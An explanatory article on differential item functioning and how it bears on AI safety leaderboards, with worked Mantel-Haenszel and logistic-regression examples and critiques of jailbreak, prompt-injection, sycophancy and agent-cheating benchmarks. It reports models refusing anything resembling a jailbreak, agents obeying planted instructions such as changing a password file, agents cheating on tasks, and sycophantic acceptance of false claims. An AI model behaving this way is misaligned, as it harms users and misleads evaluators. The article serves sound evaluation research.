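An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models from different groups have the same overall resistance but differ in their chance of resisting that item. The groups are usually families, such as all the models from one developer. An extreme case of DIF is a message that works on only one model, when that model resists almost everything else.

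Groups can differ widely in their average scores without any sign of DIF. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 models on the refusal benchmark HarmBench. Closed models averaged 0.78 and open-weight models 0.51. But when the researchers compared closed and open-weight models of similar overall refusal ability, none of the 398 items favoured either group by more than chance could explain.

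### Shifts in difficulty and in discrimination

An item's difficulty, b, differs between the families in uniform DIF, while its discrimination, a, differs in non-uniform DIF. The table gives the chance that families R and F resist each of two invented items. The first item has a = 1 for both families, but b is 0 for R and 1 for F. The second has b = 0 for both, but a is 2 for R and 0.5 for F.

| Resistance (θ) | Uniform: R | Uniform: F | Non-uniform: R | Non-uniform: F |
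|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% | 62% |

The first item is 1 logit harder for F at every level of resistance. The second favours F among models that are easy to manipulate and R among those that are hard to manipulate.

### Two procedures

Mantel and Haenszel published the simpler procedure in 1959, for retrospective studies of disease. Applied to a test item, it has four steps.

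1. Score every respondent on the rest of the test, leaving out the item under study so that it can't affect the matching.
2. Sort the respondents into bands with similar scores, and drop any band that contains only one family.
3. In each band, count how many respondents from each family resisted the item and how many gave in.
4. Combine the bands into a common odds ratio, α.

The formula for the last step is

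α = Σ(A × D / n) / Σ(B × C / n)

where A and B are the numbers from family R that resisted and gave in, C and D are the same numbers for family F, and n is the size of the band. Here is an invented case with two bands.

| Band | R resisted (A) | R gave in (B) | F resisted (C) | F gave in (D) | A × D / n | B × C / n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Higher scores | 36 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

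The columns on the right sum to 12 and 4, so α = 3. At the same overall level of resistance, the odds of resisting this item are three times as high for R as for F.

Testing organisations convert α to another scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which here gives −2.35 × ln 3 = −2.58. A negative value means that the item favours R, the reference group. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the usual classes. DIF is negligible if the absolute value is below 1 or doesn't differ significantly from zero, large if it is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1, and intermediate otherwise. If the 160 responses in the example were independent, the standard error would be 0.91. The item would then only just count as large, because 2.58 is 1.74 standard errors above 1 and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64.

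The Mantel-Haenszel procedure can miss non-uniform DIF completely. With equal numbers of models at θ = −1 and θ = 1, the non-uniform item in the first table has a common odds ratio of exactly 1, because R's disadvantage in one band cancels its advantage in the other.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds. The analyst fits the equation

logit P(resist) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × (score × group)

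in three stages, first with the score alone, then with the group added, and then with the product of the two. If adding the group significantly improves the fit, the item shows uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. In the worked case, let the score be 0 for the lower band and 1 for the higher one, and let the group be 0 for R and 1 for F. The fitted values are then β₀ = 1.10, β₁ = 1.10, β₂ = −1.10 and β₃ = 0. β₂ is the logarithm of one third, which matches the odds ratio of 3, and β₃ is zero because the ratio is the same in both bands.

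### Forty runs are not forty respondents

The evidence in the worked case is much weaker if the responses are repeated runs of a few models. Suppose the 40 runs in each cell come from four models with ten runs each, and two runs of the same model on this item have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the 95% interval around −2.58 widens to about −6.0 to 0.8. The interval now includes zero, so the item may not favour either family. If all 40 runs in each cell came from one model, the evaluator would learn almost nothing about the two families, despite having a good deal of information about four models.

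Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, ran into this problem when they looked for exam questions that favour chatbots over students. They used a 22-question school chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-question mathematical part of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered each test 20 times, and the researchers treated the 120 runs per test as "artificial students".

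Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the chemistry questions and 29 of the exam questions. Logistic regression, which also required a minimum effect size, flagged 10 on each test. For all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the published tables list opposite groups as having the advantage. The Mantel-Haenszel table lists one chemistry question as favouring chatbots, even though 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs got it right and the two groups had similar overall scores. The most likely explanation is that one of the tables has its signs reversed.

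To see how often the methods raise false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with random students in place of the chatbots. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it wrongly flagged three questions in more than 10% of the repetitions, and all three correlated only weakly with the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression, limited to questions whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.2. The check is sensible, but it couldn't reveal false alarms that come from counting 20 runs of one chatbot as 20 respondents, because each set of substitute students consisted of separate people.

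Two subject-matter experts then reviewed the chemistry questions that logistic regression had flagged. They found that the chatbots had done relatively well on questions with fixed rules, such as assigning oxidation states, and badly on questions with incomplete diagrams or subtle wording. However, the experts knew which group each question favoured before explaining why, and they didn't examine any unflagged questions for comparison.

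Using many models doesn't guarantee that they are independent. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed 1,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and they covered only 50 combinations of base family and size. With Llama models as the reference group, the share of MMLU questions with intermediate or large DIF was 30.2% for Yi models, 42.9% for Mixtral and 44.9% for Solar. In Maeda and Lu's data on about 42,000 American school-test items, only about 6% had at least intermediate DIF between girls and boys. Part of the difference is that test writers had tried to keep bias out of those items. But when many models in a family descend from the same few base models, a quirk of one base model can also look like a trait of the whole family.

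### Choosing the anchor items

To match models fairly, the analyst needs anchor items, which work alike for both families, but can only identify them by comparing models that are already fairly matched.

Suppose two model families are equally resistant, but 3 of 10 items are 1 logit harder for family F. If the analyst matches models on all ten items, they will mistake the average shift of 0.3 logits for a difference in resistance. The three biased items will then look only 0.7 logits harder for F, and the seven fair ones will look 0.3 logits easier. On the testing scale, these differences are 1.6 and 0.7, so with enough data the analyst will flag only the three biased items.

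Purification uses this first result to improve the matching. The analyst drops the flagged items from the matching score, rematches the models, retests every item, and repeats these steps until the list of flagged items stops changing. In the example, the second round correctly estimates a shift of 1 logit for each of the three biased items and zero for the fair ones.

Purification can also make the comparison worse. If 6 of the 10 items are 1 logit harder for F, the average shift is 0.6 logits. The biased items then look 0.4 logits harder for F, which counts as negligible, and the four fair items look 0.6 logits easier, which counts as intermediate. The analyst drops the four fair items, uses the six biased ones as anchors, and concludes that the families differ in resistance and that the fair items favour F by a full logit. The analyst can't tell from the responses alone which set of items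 is fair, and can't detect a bias that affects every item equally. They have to either assume that most items are fair or have outside reasons to trust particular ones.

Choosing anchors from the same data used to test the items adds a smaller problem. Some items will seem to work the same way for both families only by chance, and the analyst is most likely to choose these. Choosing the anchors with one set of models and testing the items with another addresses this problem, but not a bias that most items share, because that bias will be present in both sets.

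In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a less strict method on 315 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They chose as anchors the 40 prompts that differed least between English and the other languages, a selection they call a heuristic, and allowed even those to differ slightly instead of fixing the difference at zero. Repeating the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference changed which prompts stood out. On average, the lists of the 100 largest shifts from any two reference languages had about 55 entries in common. That is far more than chance, but the result still depends heavily on which reference language the analyst chooses.

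### Does DIF change the rankings?

A leaderboard can be right even if many of its items show DIF, because items that favour one family can offset items that favour another. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested how DIF affects rankings. They used five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, with results from 1,823 to 5,000 open models on each. The models belonged to five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi, and Mistral with Mixtral.

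They divided the models into two halves, keeping each owner's models together. In one half, they estimated the models' abilities without using the family labels, allowing for many separate abilities instead of one. They then measured how much each item favoured some families over others after accounting for these abilities. Within each subject and level of difficulty, they kept the half of the items with the smallest family differences, repeating the selection over three rounds of purification. They used the selected items to score the models in the other half, with weights that preserved the original mix of subjects and difficulty. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so no owner's models influenced the choice of items used to score them.

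Because any half-length test will reorder some models, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random sets of items as a control, with the same length and the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The table shows what happened to pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark. Kendall's τ compares the ranking on the full benchmark with the ranking on the low-DIF items. It is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated.

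| Benchmark | τ, all models | Close pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

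The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed. But on four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the close pairs reversed, more than in any of the 1,000 random sets. On MMLU-Pro, the order of two close models on the full benchmark predicted their order on the low-DIF items barely better than chance. WinoGrande showed no such effect, but it has only 1,267 items, far fewer than the others, and even random halves of it reversed a third of the close pairs.

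Differences between families explain only part of the effect. Close pairs from the same family also reversed more often than in the random sets, by about 10 points on each of the four benchmarks, so choosing low-DIF items must also change the test in some other way. For pairs from different families, the excess was a further 6.7 to 18.0 points. A different method of estimating ability reduced the total excess to between 7.5 and 23.1 points, so the existence of the effect is more certain than its size.

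Model pairs with larger score gaps swapped rank less often, but some still did. Among MMLU-Pro pairs within five points of each other, 23.6% swapped rank on the low-DIF items, compared with 4.5% on random items.

No family gained consistently. On the low-DIF items, the same Gemma models scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU but 0.5 points lower on HellaSwag. The items that favoured particular families partly overlapped between the two halves of the models, so they weren't just noise. Two language models labelled 250 of these items and 250 matched controls by content, but no feature reliably distinguished the two groups.

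Zheng and Yang show that a lead of less than a point can depend on which half of a benchmark the evaluator keeps. They don't claim that the low-DIF ranking is correct, and they say that their results don't justify removing items. All five benchmarks test capability, with no one pressing the model to change its answer, so the figures can't be applied to a manipulation test.

### The same items in other languages

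DIF can also arise between versions of a test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks. They tested whether each item became easier or harder than its English version, beyond the general effect of the language. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, 48.3% of the tested items showed significant DIF, averaged over ten languages. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the average over six languages was 31.8%. Swahili had the highest rate on both benchmarks, at 63% on MGSM (tied with Telugu) and 69% on MMLU.

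These percentages leave out the anchors, which were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. If none of the anchors had DIF, the percentages for all items would be about 36% and 24%. The researchers chose the anchors from the same data. They tested only for shifts in difficulty, because discrimination varied too much between languages to provide any anchors.

The shifts were large, averaging 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Still, an item that becomes harder for every model in Swahili doesn't favour any of them if they all take it in Swahili. It distorts the results when an evaluator compares one model's Swahili score with another's English score, or uses the item to put the Swahili and English versions on one scale.

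Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak study shows what can cause such shifts in safety items. The prompts with the most extreme shifts included six serious mistranslations, one of which turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers also reviewed 30 prompts with extreme shifts and perfect translations, and judged that 12 involved an idea or framing that didn't carry over to the other culture. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the shifts overall, so correcting the translations would remove some bad items and leave most of the DIF.

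### Bias or a second trait?

A mistranslated prompt is a good candidate for removal because the error is unrelated to how safe a model is. The main objection to removing every flagged item is that many are flagged for a different reason. The test may measure two traits, and the groups may differ on one of them.

Maeda and Lu saw signs of this in the school tests. Words such as "summarize", which tended to appear in writing tasks, were associated with items that favoured girls. If girls write better than boys with the same total score, those boys must do better on the rest of the test. The analysis flags the writing items because there are fewer of them, even though the test is supposed to include writing.

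The same can happen in a manipulation test. Suppose model family R resists false authority better than family F by 1 logit, and F resists flattery better than R by 0.25 logits. On a test with 16 flattery items and 4 false-authority items, these differences cancel, so the families have the same average resistance. The shift on the false-authority items is large enough to be flagged, while the shift on the flattery items is negligible. If an analyst deletes the flagged items, only the flattery items remain, and F looks more resistant.

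With 4 flattery items and 16 false-authority items, R is ahead by 0.75 logits on average. After matching, the false-authority items favour R by a negligible 0.25 logits and the flattery items favour F by 1 logit, so the analyst now flags the flattery items. Neither the families nor the individual items have changed, but the flags have moved because they fall on whichever kind of attempt is rarer.

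Stewart and colleagues found a similar pattern in real safety data. When they matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall HarmBench score, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 13 items and logistic regression flagged 17. HarmBench contains direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When they matched the models separately on each of these three types, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 1 item and logistic regression flagged 2. Reproducing copyrighted text depends largely on whether the model memorised it, so the copyright items probably measure more than willingness to refuse.

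But matching by type can hide real differences. If one developer's models were worse at refusing every copyright request, their copyright score would be lower too, and no single copyright item would stand out. Stewart and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the developers' models behave alike within each type. They also warn that models from one developer share training methods, which may have inflated the original number of flags.

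Whether one total score is enough for matching depends on the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two traits in their safety benchmarks, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a single dominant factor in their jailbreak prompts. The simpler structure isn't surprising, because those prompts were all harmful requests of a similar kind and the 61 "models" were about 16 models under different sampling settings.

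Sycophancy looks more like the first case. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The modes were hard to distinguish from the text of the replies, but the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. This suggests that different processes can produce similar-looking agreement. DIF between models would arise if a model prone to one mode resisted another, but the study doesn't show this.

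*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats a model as morally sycophantic if it tells both parties to a conflict that they did nothing wrong. Dropping a correct fact after a rebuttal is a different failing. If an analyst combined items for both failings into one total score, a test for differential item functioning could easily flag the rarer kind, even if every item measured what its author intended.

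There appears to be no published DIF analysis of persuasion or sycophancy items. The closest work is the HarmBench and multilingual jailbreak studies, which cover refusals. Small samples are one obstacle, since Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of respondents in each group, and manipulation studies cover far fewer models.

An evaluator who wants to compare two named models doesn't need to test whole model families. Repeated runs can show that a particular attempt manipulates one of the models more often than its results on the rest of the test predict. Random-effects models estimate this as an interaction between model and attempt. The interaction can reveal a weakness in that model, but it is not evidence about the developer's other models.

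## Public leaderboards examined

Most people see these comparisons only as a published ranking with one number per model. Four recent rankings differ in nearly every choice that can change the models' order.

*Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a news story from the Rochester Institute of Technology, ranks five chatbots by how well they resist a user's false suggestions. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes the study behind it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how 19 models acting as software agents handle planted instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an industry consortium's jailbreak test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the non-profit FAR.AI, ranks models by the cost of finding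 a jailbreak that works reliably.

| | Chatbot nudges, Dutta and colleagues | Planted instructions, Nguyen and colleagues | Jailbreaks, Maple and colleagues | Jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 in the main test | 19 | 8, all open-weight | 4 current, 3 earlier |
| What the score counts | Replies that accept a false statement about a film or novel | Runs in which the planted instruction affects what the agent does | Responses that break a published safety standard | Jailbreaks that work on over 75% of harmful requests in a subject, and the cost of finding one |
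| Format | Chat | Agent that types computer commands | One message, one reply | One message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups |
| Source of attempts | Each model's own false statements | 56 scenarios by the researchers | Published research, practitioners, community submissions | 67 mostly public techniques, combined at random or by an expert |
| Judge | Mistral Large, for the fixed question described below | GPT-4o-mini, and separately a set of automatic checks | Undisclosed group of models | GPT-5.4-mini, applying three criteria |
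| Tries | Two false statements per title | One run per task and attack | One reply per prompt | 1,500 jailbreaks, screened in three stages |
| Neutral baseline | The model judges the same statements without a nudge | 40 tasks with nothing planted, for 18 models | The same 264 requests, unaltered | The harmful requests without a jailbreak |
| Uncertainty shown | None in the table of rates | None in the main table | None | 95% intervals for the number of jailbreaks found |
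| Data released | Small sample, with the rest promised | Code | None to the public | Two abridged transcripts |

### One nudge or two

Dutta and colleagues asked each model to write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. The model then judged its own statements. Finally, a user repeated the false ones to it as if they were true. Claude resisted the false statements best, GPT and Grok were in the middle, and Gemini and DeepSeek did worst.

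This method needs no answer key, but it gives every model a different test. When the other models gave a definite verdict on GPT-5's statements about films, they were right 92–97% of the time. On Claude Opus 4's statements they were right 85–87% of the time. Claude's lead therefore probably doesn't come from easy items. (Some of the supposed falsehoods may be true, since the models also supplied the labels.)

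In another experiment, a user asked 12 models the same question about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, then asked again more explicitly. After the first question, GPT-5 confirmed such a scene in 46.1% of films and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50.0%. After the second, the rates rose to 67.9% and 55.7%. GPT-5 therefore looks more resistant than Gemini after the first question but less resistant after the second.

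About 11.6% of the films contain a Hitler reference, so a model that always denied there was one would score a perfect 0% and be wrong about more than 100 films. RIT reports that the second nudge increased agreement by 28 percent, which is easy to misread as 28 points. The average rose by about 12 points, from 40.9% to 53.3%.

### INFUSE: two judges and a spending limit

Nguyen and colleagues gave each model 40 computer tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, and planted instructions in material the model would come across. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge from the record of each run whether the planted instruction had influenced the model. Separately, a program checked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file.

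The average success rate across models was 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 15.4% with the automatic checks. For some models, however, the checks found far more successes than GPT-4o-mini did.

| Model | Runs | Success, model judge | Success, automatic checks | Tasks completed with nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,599 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
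| GPT-5.4 | 1,599 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 94 | 20.2% | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1,599 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,962 | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 599 | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% |

GPT-5.4 is the fifth most resistant of the 19 models according to the judge but the fourth most vulnerable according to the checks. The rank correlation between the two methods, calculated from the published rates, is still 0.78, so most models have roughly similar positions in both rankings.

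Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first on the judge's verdicts and seventh on the automatic checks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the 3.2% behind its first place comes from runs that hit a spending limit and shouldn't be read as robustness. An agent can't follow a planted instruction if it stops before opening the file that contains it. A limit in dollars also stops an expensive model sooner than a cheap one doing the same work.

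The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the models under test, although it was only 2.4 points more lenient towards its own family. In a blinded comparison with human labels, its agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.53, and it tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models from different developers reached 0.92. The three judges' individual rankings correlated with one another at 0.92 to 0.95, so the choice among them affects the rates more than the order.

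The number of runs per model ranged from 94 to 1,977. With 94 runs, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's 20.2% attack success rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, even if every run is independent. The mix of attacks matters more than this sampling error. In a group of 20 attacks that the researchers used for a follow-up experiment, attacks on the same model succeeded 53.0% of the time. The researchers took 98 successes from that group, more than the model's 94 runs in the main table, so the two rates must come largely from different runs.

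In the follow-up, the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% worked again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original software too, because the researchers chose only attacks that had already succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that rankings need not carry over to other tools, but there is little sign of a change in ranking in their figures. Multiplying each model's original rate by the share of attacks that worked again gives rough minimum rates in Claude Code of 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These models keep their original order, as do the three models in Codex CLI.

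### Unequal settings and favourable prompts

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the tests as run under identical conditions. But in the first stage, Timm and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a high one. They expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference put Claude and GPT at a disadvantage. They still found no reliable jailbreak on either, so the unequal settings can't explain why those two models came out ahead. If the settings had been reversed, the ranking would have been much harder to interpret.

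A ranking may also cover a different system from the one the reader uses. RIT notes that web chatbots may behave differently from the versions researchers reach through a programming interface. FAR.AI tests commercial models together with any filters the developer runs around them, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such filters.

Instructions to the model can matter as much as the choice of model. On a subset of INFUSE where agents were especially vulnerable, adding a warning about planted instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. This 44-point drop is larger than the 39-point gap between the best and worst models in the main table. The effect would be smaller on the full benchmark, but a developer who submitted a model with such a warning would still have a large advantage over one who didn't.

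Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured this kind of advantage on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting. The leaderboard lets developers supply their own prompts. They tested six models with about 40 reasonable prompts on each of 11 tasks. A model could rise from fifth place to third if it used its best prompts while the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first if its rivals used their worst prompts instead.

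Most models' published scores were also above the median for plausible prompts. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers naturally report results from the prompt that worked best during development. The experiment didn't involve manipulation, so the effect may differ in size there, but the incentive is the same wherever a developer chooses the system prompt for its own entry. A company that ships the warning to every customer can fairly claim the better score, but the leaderboard should also show how the model does without it.

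### Refusals and failures counted as resistance

Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the same requests stated plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained, or failed to understand the altered request. The judge may also have failed to understand the reply. Chance is another possibility, since each model's baseline rests on only 264 responses.

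A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak gets the same credit as one that recognizes the harmful request inside it. An evaluator could tell the two apart by putting harmless requests in the same jailbreak prompts and counting how many the model answers. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* applies a similar check to sycophancy, measuring whether a model accepts a user's correct suggestions as well as whether it resists wrong ones.

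In INFUSE, every model explicitly refused in 1% of runs or less, but planted instructions can also disrupt an agent that doesn't obey them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the most resistant models, yet its completion rate for the user's tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an instruction was present. GPT-5 followed planted instructions three times as often but finished 94.3% of the user's tasks, because it often treated the planted instruction as one more thing to do. Ranking models by attack success rate alone leaves out this trade-off.

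### Errors that grading doesn't remove

MLCommons' judge flagged 11.1% of responses to plain requests as unsafe and 18.7% of responses to jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues report that the judge wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses and misses 16.4% of unsafe ones. These figures can't all describe the same responses, because a judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any model's responses, even if all of them were safe. The error rates come from 859 human-labelled responses, which were probably harder to judge than the average response in the benchmark, so nobody can use them to correct the published scores.

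MLCommons grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, partly to reduce the effect of errors common to all models. But division doesn't cancel the effect of false alarms. Suppose the reference model is unsafe 5% of the time and another model 15% of the time. The ratio is 3, which is graded "Poor". If false alarms add 10 percentage points to both rates, they become 15% and 25%, the ratio falls to 1.7 and the grade improves to "Fair".

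Some of the detailed results also rest on very few responses. Jailbreaks have the largest effect on requests about violent crime, where they raise the share of unsafe responses from 1.56% to 16.67%. The 1.56% represents three flagged responses out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models. MLCommons withholds each model's results by type of harm until it can publish them with margins of error, which seems right.

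### Averages over unlike categories, and small gaps

*aiXamine* (2026) scores models on three kinds of jailbreak and averages the results. Claude-3.5 gets 70.54 and Gemini 3 gets 70.35, which puts them next to each other in the table.

| Kind of jailbreak | Claude-3.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (adaptive attempts) | 41.00 | 20.00 |
| Jailbroken | 99.07 | 94.90 |
| Cipher | 71.55 | 96.15 |
| Average | 70.54 | 70.35 |

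Claude-3.5 resisted adaptive attempts about twice as often as Gemini, but Gemini did much better on Cipher. Giving Cipher slightly more weight would reverse their order, as changing the mix of flattery and false authority did for the invented models A and B. The number of turns can have an even larger effect. Cisco (2026), a security vendor with its own leaderboard, reports that success rates in multi-turn tests ranged from 35 points below the single-turn rate for Nova Lite to 55 points above it for Gemini 3 Pro.

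A difference of 0.19 points wouldn't mean much even on a single kind of attempt, since models with close scores often swapped places in Zheng and Yang's analysis of knowledge tests. A leaderboard has to put one model above the other, which encourages readers to treat such small gaps as a ranking. MLCommons avoids this by using broad grades. A model with 0.6 times the reference rate and one with 1.4 times the rate are both graded "Good".

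Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 benchmarks from a security company, gives more detail beside each score. For example, the entry for cheating defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. This benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is trying to manipulate them, so it can't show which model is hardest to manipulate. The tracker's misuse benchmarks, which do involve jailbreaks, give the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, so readers won't confuse it with a rate for the best of many tries.

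### When a leaderboard replaces its items

Leaderboards need new items because old ones leak into training data or become too easy, but replacing items puts the scores before and after on different scales. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons test, jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate by an average of 19.8 points, compared with 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution that the smaller increase doesn't show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, jailbreaks and judge all changed. Among the three smaller models in version 1.0, the average increase was about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure.

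An evaluator can link two versions by running some of the same models on both. Suppose the common models average 1.0 logits of resistance on the old items, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.2 logits on the new items, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The new scale is then 1.2 times as stretched (0.6/0.5), and

new = 0.2 + 1.2 × (old − 1.0)

A model released later scores 0.8 on the new items, which means it resists 69% of attempts. The formula converts this score to 1.5 on the old scale, or 82%. The later model is therefore more resistant than a model that scored 73% on the old version, although its published percentage is lower.

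This works only if the common models haven't changed in the meantime. A commercial model can change under the same name, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, so downloaded copies of open-weight models are safer. Readers also need to know which models the versions share. MLCommons removed the models' names from the results on its page for the *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, so outsiders can't make the link themselves.

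The alternative is to keep some old items in the new version. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, explain how to do this for Duolingo's English test, whose items change constantly. They fit an item response model to each quarter's results separately, then find the stretch and shift of the scale that best align the curves of the items used in both quarters. Before the final alignment, they drop items with unstable estimates and repeatedly remove the worst-fitting tenth. They repeat the alignment for 200 random draws from the estimates so that the results reflect uncertainty about the alignment. The items' estimated positions on the scale correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data.

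Duolingo had hundreds of thousands of test-takers each quarter, while a leaderboard may have a few dozen models. If developers have trained newer models on the old items, those models will resist the shared items unusually well, and the link will make the new items look harder than they are.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated how many common systems are needed to link two tests. If two versions of a test differ only by a constant shift, a graph of new scores against old ones has a slope of 1. Costa examined two links between capability tests, based on seven and six systems. With so few systems, the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for an analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 common systems, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Fewer would be needed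 if the systems covered more of the old scale.

The first link, between two versions of a test that measures how long a task an AI system can complete, had a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale. A system that scored four times as high as another on the old version would be expected to score about 5.3 times as high on the new one, so even a 20% stretch matters. The other link, between two versions of MMLU, used six systems. Its slope was 0.98 in logits and 1.31 in percentage points, so whether the scale appeared to stretch depended on the units. MLCommons tested eight models in version 1.0. Costa's figures suggest that even if all eight had also taken version 0.5, their scores could reveal only a large change in the scale.

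### Releasing results item by item

Outsiders can't check for most of these problems from a table of averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish, by default, each item, the test conditions, and every model's response and score. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. For jailbreaks, Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page already offers item-level results for ten models. It keeps different judges' verdicts separate, so readers can see whether a ranking depends on the judge.

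MLCommons has good reasons to withhold its prompts, because published jailbreaks could help attackers and developers could train on them. But most of the analyses in earlier sections don't require the prompts' wording. An evaluator can publish a table of results with a code number for each item and labels for the type of attempt, the format and the judge. Others could then reweight the categories, drop attempts taken from one model, test for differential item functioning and calculate error margins that allow for the choice of items. They would still need the text to find mistranslated or harmless items, and MLCommons could give them access to it under the controlled reviews it already offers.

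### When a ranking is good enough

Many of these flaws matter less when the gap between models is large. FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 jailbreaks on each model and found 63 that worked reliably on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 500 jailbreaks put together by an expert, 385 worked reliably on Grok, 231 on Gemini, and none on the other two. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of calculating the cost change the dollar figures but not the order of the models. Their judge missed about 24% of successful responses, so a jailbreak that works 90% of the time would appear to work 69% of the time, which is below the cut-off. Some reliable jailbreaks therefore probably went uncounted, but errors of that size are unlikely to have reduced a count in the hundreds to zero.

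The same is true of Claude's lead in the film experiment. The two Claude models confirmed the Hitler scene in 5% and 8% of films after the first question, while every other model did so in at least 33%. Mistral Large's mistakes as a judge could shift those rates by several points without closing the gap.

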